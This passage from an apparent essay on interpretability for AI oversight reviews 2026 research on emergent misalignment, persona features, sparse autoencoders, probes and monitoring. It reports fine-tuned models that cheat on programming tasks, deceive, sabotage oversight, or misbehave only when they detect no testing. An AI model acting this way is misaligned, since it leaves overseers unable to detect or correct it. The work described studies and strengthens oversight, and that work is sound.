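The model trained on 5% bad data may have been perfectly safe, in which case the feature gave a useful warning about the data but a false alarm about the model. The evidence is more convincing for models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They also scored 0% on the main test, and the feature was more active in them too. Using other behavioral tests, Wang and colleagues found that these models were more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The feature was a good reason to run those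 tests but didn't replace them.

The feature also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had picked the feature by studying misaligned models from the same experiments. They acknowledge that their case was easy, since they already knew what bad behavior to look for, a grader could recognize it, and the fine-tuning was so short that little else had changed inside the model.

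In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts from other subjects. A few such prompts would often have been enough to reveal the misalignment. At a rate of 27%, the chance of seeing no misaligned answers in ten independent tries is about 4% (0.73¹⁰).

Internal evidence would be much more useful for a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, or only when it detects no signs of testing. But researchers also have the fewest confirmed examples of misbehavior from such models to check their measurements against.

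### Predicting misalignment before it happens

Research in 2026 has made the character explanation more credible. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and other adjustments brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

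Finding a feature in a model that has already gone wrong falls well short of predicting the failure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by locating the relevant part of the activations before anyone has trained a misaligned model, and by comparing its effects with those of randomly chosen parts. This comparison matters because a large enough change to a model's activations may alter its behavior regardless of what the change represents.

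Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closest to what an overseer would want. Misalignment after narrow training is uneven, so a model may answer one question viciously and the next politely. The researchers report that a model's activations on a question *before* the training can be used to predict how well aligned its answers to that question will be afterward. A developer could use such a method to decide which questions to check first. The sensible baseline would be a person who reads the training data and guesses which questions will get misaligned answers.

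### Where internal evidence fails

In a 2025 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said it was giving this research lower priority. The same year, Wang and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders had led them to an answer faster than simpler methods would have. Both reports can be right, because a list of two million features may be useful for finding a hypothesis but still be a poor detector once researchers know what they are looking for.

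Li, Kaufmann and colleagues mention other reasons for caution. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so a "deception" feature in one may have no counterpart in the other. Features that control a model's behavior on one kind of text may not control it on another. In their own networks, disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a researcher who tested a mechanism only on familiar strings could easily have dismissed it as unimportant.

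Model size is also a problem, mainly for checking the measurements. OpenAI took its measurements from GPT-4o, and Anthropic takes them from its latest models. But nobody has a list of the rules a frontier model might have learned, like the one the researchers had for the parentheses task. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sensibly proposes testing interpretations by their predictions. One of its examples is a translation system that gets people's gender wrong. Researchers might conclude that the system infers gender from a person's profession, or that it represents gender directly, and both interpretations might hold up when others repeat the analysis. To choose between them, the researchers should do as Ines and Tom did and try cases where the two interpretations predict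 different results. By this standard, an interpretation that predicts nothing new isn't ready for use in oversight.

### What an overseer can do now

Before release, stress tests are still the most dependable tool. Auditors can vary the camera, the currency or the wording, and can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If a developer has fine-tuned the model, comparing its features before and after fine-tuning takes little extra work, and the 5% result suggests that it can be useful. This comparison requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital that rents a model would have to ask the developer for the results.

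If dangerous models are rare, most internal alarms will be false, so an alarm should lead to more testing before anyone concludes that the model is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 training runs produce a dangerous model, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. The alarm would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so a flagged model would have about a 15% chance of being dangerous. That is still about fifteen times the original 1% risk, which is a good reason to test for another week.

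While a model is in use, overseers mostly rely on other AI models that read its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Probes could provide a second check, since they don't depend on what the model writes. But the lira sign case shows why overseers should test a probe on altered inputs before relying on it, and keep testing it as the users change.

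Investigators of an incident can recreate the situation and change one thing at a time, as AISI did with Mythos 5. If they have the weights, they can also suppress a feature and see whether the behavior disappears. Internal evidence is easier to use after an incident than in an audit because the investigators already know which behavior they have to explain.

### Did any of this require a verdict on understanding?

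None of these predictions required deciding whether the model understands. Researchers based them on a pattern of attention, a stored intermediate result and a feature for unpleasant characters. Deciding whether GPT-4o understands computer security would not have let anyone predict that training it on insecure code would lead it to recommend bank robbery. Saying that Llama understands prices also doesn't help identify which of its answers about lira will be wrong, because that verdict is the same for every question, while the internal measurement varies from one question to another.

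Queloz and Beckmann could answer that their verdicts about understanding apply to particular cases. They ask whether sound circuitry is active and controls a given answer, which counterfactual simulation comes close to measuring. Llama might then understand what it is doing when it answers one question about prices but not when it answers the next. But a verdict reached this way follows from the measurement and gives no further information.

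The structural view helped Huang and colleagues decide where to look before they measured anything. They started from the idea that a model that succeeds systematically must have a mechanism that carries out the right procedure. This worked well for prices and names. It would have worked less well for the parentheses, because a researcher who kept only the attention heads that help apply the nesting rule would have discarded some of the best signs of it.
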